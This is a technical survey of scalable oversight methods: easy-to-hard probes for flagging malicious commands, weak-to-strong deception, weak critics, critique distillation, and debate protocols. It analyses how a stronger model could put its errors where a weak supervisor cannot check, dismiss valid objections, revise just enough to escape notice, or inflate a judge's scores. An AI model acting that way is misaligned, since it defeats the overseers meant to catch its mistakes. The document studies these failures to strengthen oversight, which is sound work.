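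Canavan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training on easy tasks improved results on harder ones, and their own stress tests were more demanding. They trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Methods that learned from unlabelled commands stayed at or below 0.75 when at least 99% of those commands were safe, as they would be in most real monitoring. This imbalance didn't affect the easy-to-hard probe because it never trained on the commands.

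The easy-to-hard probe transferred impressively from comparing numbers to detecting attacks, but this didn't hold for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where its AUC was 0.67. An unsupervised probe on the same model reached 0.75 with a balanced set of commands. On the political statements, the easy-to-hard probe also followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Comparisons between numbers have no political leaning, so the probe couldn't learn to ignore it from the easy data.

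Adding easy examples that vary in political leaning might fix that case, but only because the researchers know what went wrong. In these tests, the researchers also read the model's activations rather than fine-tuning it, so the results don't show how well a model fine-tuned on easy tasks would do. The best recent evidence therefore supports easy-to-hard training as a useful starting point, but how much it helps depends on the model and on which other features are prominent.

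### Diverging where the supervisor is ignorant

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor overall and still make its mistakes where the supervisor is least able to notice them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, investigated whether strong models behave well on matters their supervisor understands and badly on matters it doesn't, a pattern they call "weak-to-strong deception".

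In these experiments, a weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless responses while the student also had a competing goal. In one version, the training loss pushed the student further towards the harmful response whenever it already leaned that way. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

The researchers counted a model as "knowing" the answer to a test example if, after training on ground truth, it gave the right choice at least 75% probability. They then took the examples that the student got right without the competing goal but wrong with it. The *deception score* is the share of these examples that the strong model knew and the weak model didn't.

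In the reward-model experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model. They rose as the gap in ability between student and supervisor widened. The pattern also appeared when the student's labels gave only the supervisor's preferences, without its confidence in them. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more inclined to deceive weak supervisors.

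The first version of the experiment has a simpler explanation. Let $m$ be the probability that the student gives to the harmless response, and $t$ the probability in the supervisor's label. When $m$ is below 0.5, the training loss changes the student's preference for the harmless response in proportion to

$$t-m-0.5\,m=t-1.5\,m,$$

where the extra $0.5\,m$ comes from the competing goal. Suppose $m=0.45$. If the supervisor is sure ($t=0.95$), the result is $+0.275$ and the student moves towards the harmless response. If the supervisor is unsure ($t=0.55$), the result is $-0.125$ and the student moves away from it. The student therefore goes wrong where its supervisor is ignorant, even if it has no idea what the supervisor knows.

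This calculation doesn't apply directly when the labels don't show the supervisor's confidence. But a supervisor's labels are still wrong more often on examples it doesn't understand, so they give the intended goal less support there. Yang and colleagues also tried training on only the labels that were both correct and confident, and the deception score didn't fall. This result is consistent with their suggestion that the student can infer what its supervisor doesn't know, but equally consistent with a student that had no guidance on the examples its supervisor didn't understand and followed the competing goal.

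The researchers imposed that goal themselves, so the experiment can't show that models develop one on their own. When they looked for deception without it, stronger students again made more errors in the same region, but the researchers acknowledge that the supervisor's wrong labels could explain this. The results are good evidence that a conflict between goals can shift errors into areas the supervisor can't check, but only weak evidence that the student aims for those areas.

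The supervisor has the same difficulty finding the errors either way. If it checks only the examples it understands, it will underestimate how often the student is wrong. Placing a model of intermediate ability between the supervisor and the student lowered the deception score somewhat, as one would expect if the intermediate model understands some examples that the supervisor doesn't.

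## Can a weak critic help where a weak judge cannot?

Training uses a weak model's label as given, so a wrong label pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Jin and colleagues propose that the weak model comment on the answer instead, which they call *weak-critic strong oversight*. The stronger model reads the comment and either revises its answer or keeps it. If the stronger model can tell good comments from bad ones, a wrong comment does less harm than a wrong label.

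*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software patch that shows the appeal of a weak critic. A coding agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject certain lookups unless their value was true or false. Its patch included its own test and accepted a value only if it was in `(True, False)`. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still got through and the patch failed the official tests. A reviewer who couldn't have written the fix might still have asked what happens when the value is 1. The agent could then have run the code to find out.

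### What the stronger model has to do

Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and a weak model misjudges 30% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. As a judge, it rejects 18 right answers and accepts 12 wrong ones, and training uses all 30 mistakes. As a critic, it objects to the same 18 right answers and to 28 wrong ones.

The result depends on how the policy responds to the objections. Suppose revising a wrong answer fixes it two thirds of the time, and revising a right answer always makes it wrong. A policy that revises its answer after every objection fixes about 19 answers and spoils 18, for almost no gain. A policy that ignores 15 of the 18 mistaken objections and 7 of the 28 valid ones fixes 14 answers and spoils 3, which leaves it with 71 right.

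A policy that dismisses an objection is judging its own answer, but this is easier than usual. It only has to decide whether one objection is correct, rather than search the whole answer for faults. Objections are therefore most useful when the policy wouldn't find a fault alone but would recognize it once it was pointed out.

In general, let $p$ be the chance that the first answer is right, $u$ the chance that revision corrects a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after revision is

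$$p+(1-p)\,u-p\,b .$$

With $u=0.15$ and $b=0.10$, revision raises accuracy by 5 points when the policy starts at 40% and lowers it by 5 points when the policy starts at 80%. As a policy improves, it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones that revision could make wrong, so a critic that once helped can become harmful. The policy can avoid this only if it also gets better at dismissing bad comments.

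The price of the arrangement is that the stronger model has the last word. If it is overconfident, it dismisses valid objections and nothing changes, whereas a judge's rejection would at least have cost the answer its reward. A policy with aims that conflict with the critic's could ignore any comment that got in the way, or revise just enough that the critic no longer noticed the fault. (In debate, the critic argues before a judge instead, so the policy doesn't decide.)

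### Answer, critique, revision

Jin and colleagues first tested the idea without training any model. The strong model answered a question, the weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it given the question, the original answer and the comment. They ran up to 16 of these sequences, or chains, per question.

The strong model was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion. This pair was tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. For the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the strong model was instead Qwen3-8B and the critic was Qwen3-1.7B, and both reasoned at length before answering.

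The results are reported as pass@$k$, the share of problems where at least one of the first $k$ final answers is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For larger $k$, pass@$k$ may be well above the accuracy a user would get, because picking out the right answer would require an answer key or a checker.

To test whether the quality of the critique matters, the researchers also chose one critique from the first $k$ chains and reused it with all $k$ first answers. When such chains existed, they took the "best" critique from one in which a wrong answer had become right, and the "worst" from one in which a right answer had become wrong. In a third version, they picked the critique at random.

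| Benchmark | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | No critique or revision | 50.5% | 74.8% | 83.8% |
| | A new critique for each answer | 52.0% | 77.3% | 90.4% |
| | Best critique, reused | 51.5% | 80.3% | 92.4% |
| | Random critique, reused | 52.0% | 72.2% | 87.4% |
| | Worst critique, reused | 51.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| IFEval | No critique or revision | 61.6% | 72.3% | 77.8% |
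| | A new critique for each answer | 72.1% | 84.6% | 90.8% |
| | Best critique, reused | 73.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| | Random critique, reused | 71.3% | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| | Worst critique, reused | 68.3% | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| AIME | No critique or revision | 71.7% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| | A new critique for each answer | 75.0% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

The Qwen critic was much weaker than the model it commented on, solving only 40% of the AIME problems on its first attempt. Jin and colleagues conclude that weak critiques improve strong models across tasks and that good critiques help more than bad ones.

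On GPQA, the worst critiques reduced pass@4 from 74.8% to 68.2%, so the strong model did not reliably ignore bad advice. Part of that drop may come from giving every chain the same comment, which makes the revised answers more alike, whereas pass@$k$ benefits from variety. Even the random critique led to a lower pass@4 than no critique.

### How much of the gain comes from the critic?

The experiment doesn't test whether the strong model improves when it revises its answer without a critique. On IFEval, revision alone could account for most of the result. Even the worst critiques gave 68.3% at one attempt, compared with 61.6% for no critique. A model that has missed a word limit may only need to reread the instructions, and any request to revise lets it do that.

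With one attempt ($k=1$), there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst versions should be the same experiment. On GPQA they nearly agree, but on IFEval they range from 68.3% to 73.8%. Either the revisions vary that much from one sample to the next, or the selection drew on more chains than the paper describes. The IFEval results at $k=16$ don't have this problem, and the worst critiques still beat no critique by 10 points.

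Each chain also uses two answers from the strong model, while the baseline uses one, so a budget of 16 strong-model answers allows eight chains or 16 direct attempts. At that budget, the critic method still scores much higher on IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%) and slightly higher on GPQA (86.4% against 83.8%), but lower on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%). With only two strong-model answers, direct attempts score higher on GPQA (62.1% against 52.0%). This comparison puts the critic method at a disadvantage because its score ignores the first drafts, but someone with an answer key could use the same compute for either method.

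Pass@16 is also a generous measure on GPQA because each question has four options, so random guessing would get at least one of 16 answers right 99% of the time. Critiques that only made the strong model try other options would raise pass@16 without making any single answer more reliable. Pass@1 is a safer measure, and the gain there is 1.5 points on GPQA, or about three of 198 questions, and two of 60 problems on AIME.

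Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran the missing comparison on an older task, summarizing one aspect of a text. Their models wrote a summary, then revised it either with or without a critique of their own. Revising with a critique gave better summaries only when the model sampled several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Revising without a critique appeared to be at least as good when the model could also pick the best of eight revisions. Small models gained little or nothing either way. The same model wrote and critiqued each summary, so a separate critic with different blind spots might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that the critique caused the improvement.

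### Distilling the critique into the policy

Revision at inference leaves the policy unchanged, and it needs the critic every time. Jin and colleagues therefore train the policy to answer as it would have done after reading the comment. They call the method *on-policy critique distillation* (OPCD). "On-policy" means that the answers come from the current policy, and "distillation" means training one model to match another's probabilities. Each round has four steps:

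1. The policy writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak critic comments on each answer.
3. The policy revises each answer in light of the comment.
4. A filter keeps the question, first answer and comment if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a rubric for being relevant and useful.

The policy then trains on the kept set $S$ by minimizing

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y,f)\in S}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]\Big).$$

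Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the first answer and $f$ the comment. At each position $t$, the policy predicts the next token twice from the same partial answer $y_{<t}$, once without the comment (the student, on the left) and once with the comment in its prompt (the teacher, on the right). The KL term measures how much the two predictions differ, and "stopgrad" blocks gradients through the teacher's prediction, so training can reduce the difference only by changing the student's. The loss sums these differences over the whole answer and averages them over the kept examples.

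Suppose that at some point in the answer, the student would write "divide" with probability 80% and "multiply" with probability 20%. The teacher, which is the same network with the comment in its context, gives 30% and 70%. The KL term is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.3)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.7)\approx0.53$, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Training therefore makes "multiply" the student's more likely choice at that point, even without the comment.

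The method computes the loss only on the first answer. It uses the revised answer only to test the comment, then discards the revision. This keeps the training text close to what the policy actually writes, but much of that text may be a wrong answer, and the teacher has to indicate a better way to continue at each point in it.

Overconfidence can prevent the policy from learning from a valid comment. If the comment doesn't change the policy's predictions, the student's and teacher's predictions are identical, so the loss is zero.

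### What the training runs found

For science questions, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the critic. They used the 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set, 129 for training and 121 for validation. For instruction following, they trained Phi-4 on 2,500 examples from Magpie, a public dataset, and used IFEval for validation. The critic was Phi-4-mini, which they first fine-tuned for this role on another 2,500 Magpie examples.

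| Validation measure | Start | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average accuracy | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| IFEval, pass@8 | 76.0% | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| GPQA, average accuracy | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| GPQA, pass@8 | 70.3% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The IFEval gain was substantial and lasted to the end of training. It was about two thirds of the gain that critique and revision had achieved at inference, although the critic had been trained further since then.

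On GPQA, average accuracy peaked in the sixth of ten rounds and then lost most of its gain. The last checkpoint was 1 point above the start, or about one question out of 121. Identifying the peak requires labelled questions. Pass@8 dipped below its starting value along the way but peaked in the last round, so no checkpoint was best on both measures.

Training should reduce the GPQA loss, but it rose in every round, from 4.1 to 16.1, and accuracy on the training questions barely changed. Jin and colleagues suggest that reasoning produces noisier signals because every step has to be right. The loss is summed over tokens, so longer answers could also have raised it. The GPQA result comes from one run with few questions, so it is weak evidence that OPCD improves reasoning.

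### The answer key in the filter

The critic in OPCD needs no ground truth, but the filter does, because it checks the revised answer against the correct one. Ordinary RLVR could have used the same answer keys directly.

The filter could produce a gain even with a critic that does no better than chance. Suppose the critic recommends one of four options at random, and the policy always follows the recommendation. The filter discards the three quarters of revised answers that are wrong, so every comment it keeps recommends the right option. The policy then trains only on good advice, which was selected using the answer key. The rubric might not prevent this, because a comment that names the right option looks relevant and useful. Jin and colleagues don't specify who or what applies the rubric.

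The filter also doesn't require the first answer to have been wrong. An unhelpful comment passes the correctness test if the policy's answer was already right and stayed right after the comment.

OPCD could still be used without the correctness test. The policy would learn to answer as it does after reading the critic's comments, good or bad, and it would improve if revision fixes more answers than it spoils. At inference, unfiltered comments accompanied a 10.5-point gain on IFEval at one attempt, though some or all of that gain may come from revising itself. On GPQA, the gain was 1.5 points. An unfiltered version might work for following instructions and do little for science questions, though the GPQA training used other models.

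A developer could replace the answer key with another filter, but the earlier problems return. If the filter is the rubric alone, whoever uses it is a judge, so assumption (b) applies. Keeping only the comments after which most revisions give the same answer is a majority vote, which makes the policy more likely to give the answers it already gives most often.

A fair test of the critic would train the same policy in several ways on the same questions:

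| Comments | Correctness filter | What the run would measure |
|---|---|---|
| The weak critic's | No | The method without ground truth |
| A fixed request to check the answer and correct mistakes | No | The benefit of revising |
| The weak critic's, shuffled between questions | No | The benefit of any comment that sounds specific |
| A fixed request to check the answer and correct mistakes | Yes | What the answer key adds to plain revision |
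| The weak critic's | Yes | OPCD as published |
| None (RLVR) | Not needed | What the answer key achieves alone |

If the first run beat the second and third, the content of the weak critic's comments would explain some of the gain. If OPCD as published beat RLVR and the filtered run with fixed requests, weak critiques would be useful even to someone who has an answer key. The researchers would need several runs of each kind and would have to fix the final checkpoint in advance. In the unfiltered runs, they should use the answer key only for scoring at the end. Jin and colleagues compare each of their training runs only with its own starting point.

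### Training the critic

An untrained weak critic may spoil as many answers as it fixes, so several groups have trained critics to do better. *RL4F* (2023), an early example, rewarded a critic according to how well a fixed GPT-3 did on the task when given its comments. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming. Its critic, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters, commented on a program, a fixed model revised the program, and the critic earned a reward if the revision passed the problem's unit tests. When in use, the critic never saw the tests' output.

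They trained it on a copy of the same model and then paired it with the stronger GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone solved 20.6% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and the untrained Qwen model solved 7.9%. "Fixed" and "spoiled" are percentages of all the programs.

| Critic for GPT-4o | Fixed | Spoiled | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 3.5% | 3.9% | 20.2% |
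| GPT-4o itself | 2.3% | 1.9% | 21.0% |
| Qwen, trained | 5.0% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen, untrained, five rounds | 5.2% | 6.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen, trained, five rounds | 7.9% | 3.0% | 25.5% |

This is better evidence for weak critics than the OPCD experiments. The critic was much worse than GPT-4o at solving these problems, the comparison includes GPT-4o's own critiques, and nobody filtered the critiques by correctness at test time. But the result doesn't hold on every benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, which has more recent problems and where the two models were about equally good, the untrained critic raised GPT-4o from 32.3% to 35.4% and the trained one only to 33.4%.

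Xie and colleagues also write that, before training, critics weaker than the model they advise typically make it worse, but the results in their table are mixed. In the three pairings with a smaller critic, performance fell by 9% in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 30% in the third. These percentages are relative to low starting scores, which probably amount to a few problems each. The smaller critics also saw the results of running the code.

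A critic must judge whether an answer is right and give feedback that helps improve it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, call these abilities *discriminability* and *helpfulness*, and found that rewards based only on the revised answer neglect discriminability. When the critic got a point for each revised answer that was right, it became too conservative and encouraged the policy to leave its answers alone. Subtracting a point when the first answer had also been right made little difference. The critic can't affect the first answer, so the subtraction doesn't change which comments earn the most reward. A third reward gave 1 point for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. This made the critic too aggressive, and the policy changed more right answers to wrong ones.

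Critique-RL trains a critic in two stages. The first stage rewards the critic for correctly judging whether an answer is right. The second rewards it for the correctness of the revised answer, keeps the first reward at a lower weight, and adds a KL penalty so that the critic stays close to its stage-one version. Both stages use the answer key, but the critic doesn't need it after training.

With a Qwen2.5-7B policy and a critic of the same size, accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 45.7% to 58.4%. Training the policy to revise its own answers without a critic, using an existing method called SCoRe, raised accuracy to 56.5%. So most of the improvement was available without a separate critic, although Critique-RL left the policy unchanged during the critic's reinforcement learning.

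The gains shrank when the critic was much weaker than the policy. A 7-billion-parameter critic raised a 72-billion-parameter policy from 79.1% to 80.3% on MATH-500 and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA, a harder set outside the critic's training. On TheoremQA, the critic judged 46.6% of answers correctly, less than the 79% it would have scored by calling every answer wrong. A critic trained with Xie and colleagues' recipe judged 79.4% of answers correctly on MATH-500 and 21.1% on TheoremQA. Those figures almost match the policy's accuracy on each set, as they would if the critic approved nearly every answer.

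These methods still use ground truth, but at a different step. The critic learns from answer keys or unit tests on some problems and then comments on others. If those are harder, this is easy-to-hard generalization. The critiques themselves can also draw on the answer key. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a stronger model improved by learning from a weaker model's revisions, but those revisions followed critiques written with access to the correct answers.

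Summaries have no answer key, so Xi and colleagues used a reward model instead. The critic raised the summaries' average score from 19.7 to 20.8, but the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores. This shows that the critic can learn to raise a judge's scores, with all the over-optimization risks of using a judge.

### Critics that help people find faults

In earlier work, the critic advised a person instead of the policy. This reverses the roles, because a capable model writes the comment and the person, who might be weaker, makes the final decision. The policy can't simply ignore a valid objection, but the person has to tell valid objections from invented ones.

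Saunders and colleagues asked people to list the flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques from a model. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. A longer list could include bad suggestions they had accepted, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the critiques helped reviewers find more flaws with little loss of accuracy.

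The models could often identify a poor summary without being able to state what was wrong with it, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. A critic's comments may therefore leave out faults that the critic can detect.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted faults for training as well as testing. Contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked critiques of the edited code, and the team used those rankings to train a new critic, CriticGPT, by RLHF. Planting bugs is an easy way to get ground truth, because the person who inserts a bug knows where it is, but it only teaches the critic about the kinds of bug people can think of.

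CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems, and longer critiques contained more real bugs and more nonexistent ones. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

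A critic may draw a reviewer's attention away from faults that the critic missed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who had read an automated review found barely any planted issues that the review hadn't listed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert developers find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

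More critics don't remove the trade-off either. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) found that adding AI reviewers caught more important bugs but also raised more false alarms. Having a model validate the reviewers' comments reduced the false alarms but could discard real bugs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that LLMs tend to fault code that meets its requirements, and links biases in their verdicts to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes, which a critic has to provide.

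### Comments that somebody can check

Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest when a comment is useful. The researchers asked language model reviewers to accept or reject patches written by GPT-5.4, or to say they were uncertain. They varied the comments and other evidence that the reviewers saw.

On 15 artificial patches, each with one piece of logic removed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught 7% of the faults unaided and all of them when told exactly what was missing. A correct hint can thus make up for a lot of weakness in a judge. But the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it. On real patches, where the hints were a program's unchecked suggestions, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the faulty patches and 86% of the good ones.

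When the reviewers were also given the official test results, five of the six caught more faults and rejected fewer good patches, and two of them made no mistakes on 122 patches. Those tests also define which patches count as correct, so this mainly shows that a weak reviewer can read a reliable result. When the pipeline had to write its own tests that failed on the original code, reviewers caught 76% of the faulty patches but still rejected 66% of the good ones.

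The question about the number 1 in Django would have worked because the policy could have answered it by running one line of code. When a tool can check an objection this way, the policy can safely dismiss it if it is mistaken and has little reason to dismiss it if it is valid. When no tool can check the objection, the policy has to assess it with the same judgement that produced the answer.

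## Does debate make up for a weak judge?

A policy that decides for itself which objections to accept can dismiss a valid one without penalty. In *debate*, a judge makes that decision instead. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and the judge reads both sides and picks a winner. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models by having them play this zero-sum game against each other.

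Debate rests on the claim that it is harder for a debater to sustain a lie than to refute one. If so, a judge who can't solve a task may still be able to settle a dispute about it, as long as the debaters narrow the dispute to a single step that the judge can check.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. The judge can add and has time to test one number, but not all 64. The right answer is 18, but Alice says 19 because she counted 57 as prime.

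1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims 11 primes from 1 to 32 and 8 from 33 to 64. The judge checks that these add up to 19.
2. Bob disputes the second half, which really contains 7.
3. Alice divides that half again, claiming 4 primes from 33 to 48 and 4 from 49 to 64. Bob disputes the second figure, which should be 3.
4. After four more divisions, they disagree only about 57. The judge finds that 57 is 3 × 19, and Bob wins.

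The judge checked six sums and one number. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 divisions. If a total is false, at least one of its halves must be false too, so Bob can always trace the error to a single number. If Alice had said 18 and divided it honestly, Bob would have had nothing false to point to.

Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory. Let $H$ be a judge who can do only a short calculation. Alice can win a debate about question $q$ if

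$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1.$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she can respond in a way that still lets her convince the judge. A judge who sees only one statement can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Longer debates extend this to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect play, which may need far more computing power than any real model has. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

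"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A judge network that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The debaters couldn't lie about what a pixel showed, so the experiment tested whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters, but not whether it helps one who reasons less well.

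### When nobody can find the faulty step

Bob won the argument about primes because he could tell which half was wrong. A dishonest debater can sometimes stop an opponent from finding the error by breaking an easy question into hard ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this *obfuscated arguments* problem with a very large number $N$ that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that $N$ isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

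Alice claims that $N$ is prime. She divides the numbers up to $\sqrt N$ into ten intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob has a one in ten chance of picking the interval with the factor, and then Alice divides it again. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he fails to find the flaw, because an honest argument about a prime number would look the same.

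Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Barnes (2020) with identifying the problem and note that it arose naturally in experiments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes those experiments as debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed an earlier remedy, with protocols that let an honest debater win using a manageable amount of computation even if the opponent uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every part works.

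The 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, keeps the narrowing but changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true in combination.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

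At the last step, Alice receives a reward of $a\,(o-\hat p)$ and Bob loses the same amount. Here $\hat p$ is Bob's probability, $o$ is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she accepted it. In earlier rounds she is rewarded, at lower rates, for finding inconsistencies between Bob's successive estimates.

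In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, yet together they imply that $N$ isn't prime. Suppose a person could check the claim Alice picks. If she picks at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Bob no longer has to know where the factor is, but Alice would have to know to gain on average.

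The protocol can be this lenient towards Bob only if small doubts about subclaims don't overturn honest arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of changing. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho=4$. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has $\rho=10$. If exactly one step is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails.

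This is a serious restriction, because many proofs and programs fail if a single step is wrong. The protocol guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this minimum is about 0.004 for $\rho=4$ and 0.0001 for $\rho=10$, compared with a maximum of 1 in the last round. If the argument is less stable than the developer assumed, an honest prover has no guarantee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then errs towards rejecting true claims instead of accepting false ones.

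The theory also assumes that an honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim it raises, and that training reaches an equilibrium of the game. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, or about a billion for ten subclaims, so each round can have only a few. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.) In practice the incentives may not work as intended. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, built the first full version with reinforcement learning and language models. They matched the rewards closely to the theory, but still present the work as a study of misaligned incentives.

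### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. In the standard version, which the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents as a stand-in for RLHF, the model has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. A judge who always agrees with it is therefore right only half the time, which makes this version easy for debate to beat. In *open consultancy*, the model instead defends the answer it chose, as a policy in training would.

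Early tests of debate gave mixed results. Michael and colleagues report that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. Debate worked better when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge hadn't read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) then showed that training the debaters could also improve judges' accuracy, after an earlier attempt had produced no significant gain.

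But a judge who hasn't read the story may benefit mainly from seeing the quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this advantage by showing the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. A model stronger than the judge proposed the answer and argued for it, and an equally strong critic could agree or disagree. The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

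The table compares debate with open consultancy. The gain is in macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, with the figure for consultancy first and the one for debate second.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
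|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

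The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, consultancy did better and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat this figure as more reliable. They didn't repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt.

They propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarize them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges did less checking when they had a critic's comments. In all five pairings, the debating model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so a generation-verification gap alone was not enough for debate to help.

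Where debate worked, it mainly reduced how often the judge approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. This would be valuable in training, where approving a wrong answer tends to do more harm than rejecting a correct one.

Most of the benefit came from one independent critique. When the judge read only the proposed answer and the critic's opening comment, it did about as well as after a full debate and reached the same verdict at least 94% of the time. On the programming problems, the judge did worse with a second consultant in place of the critic, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit.

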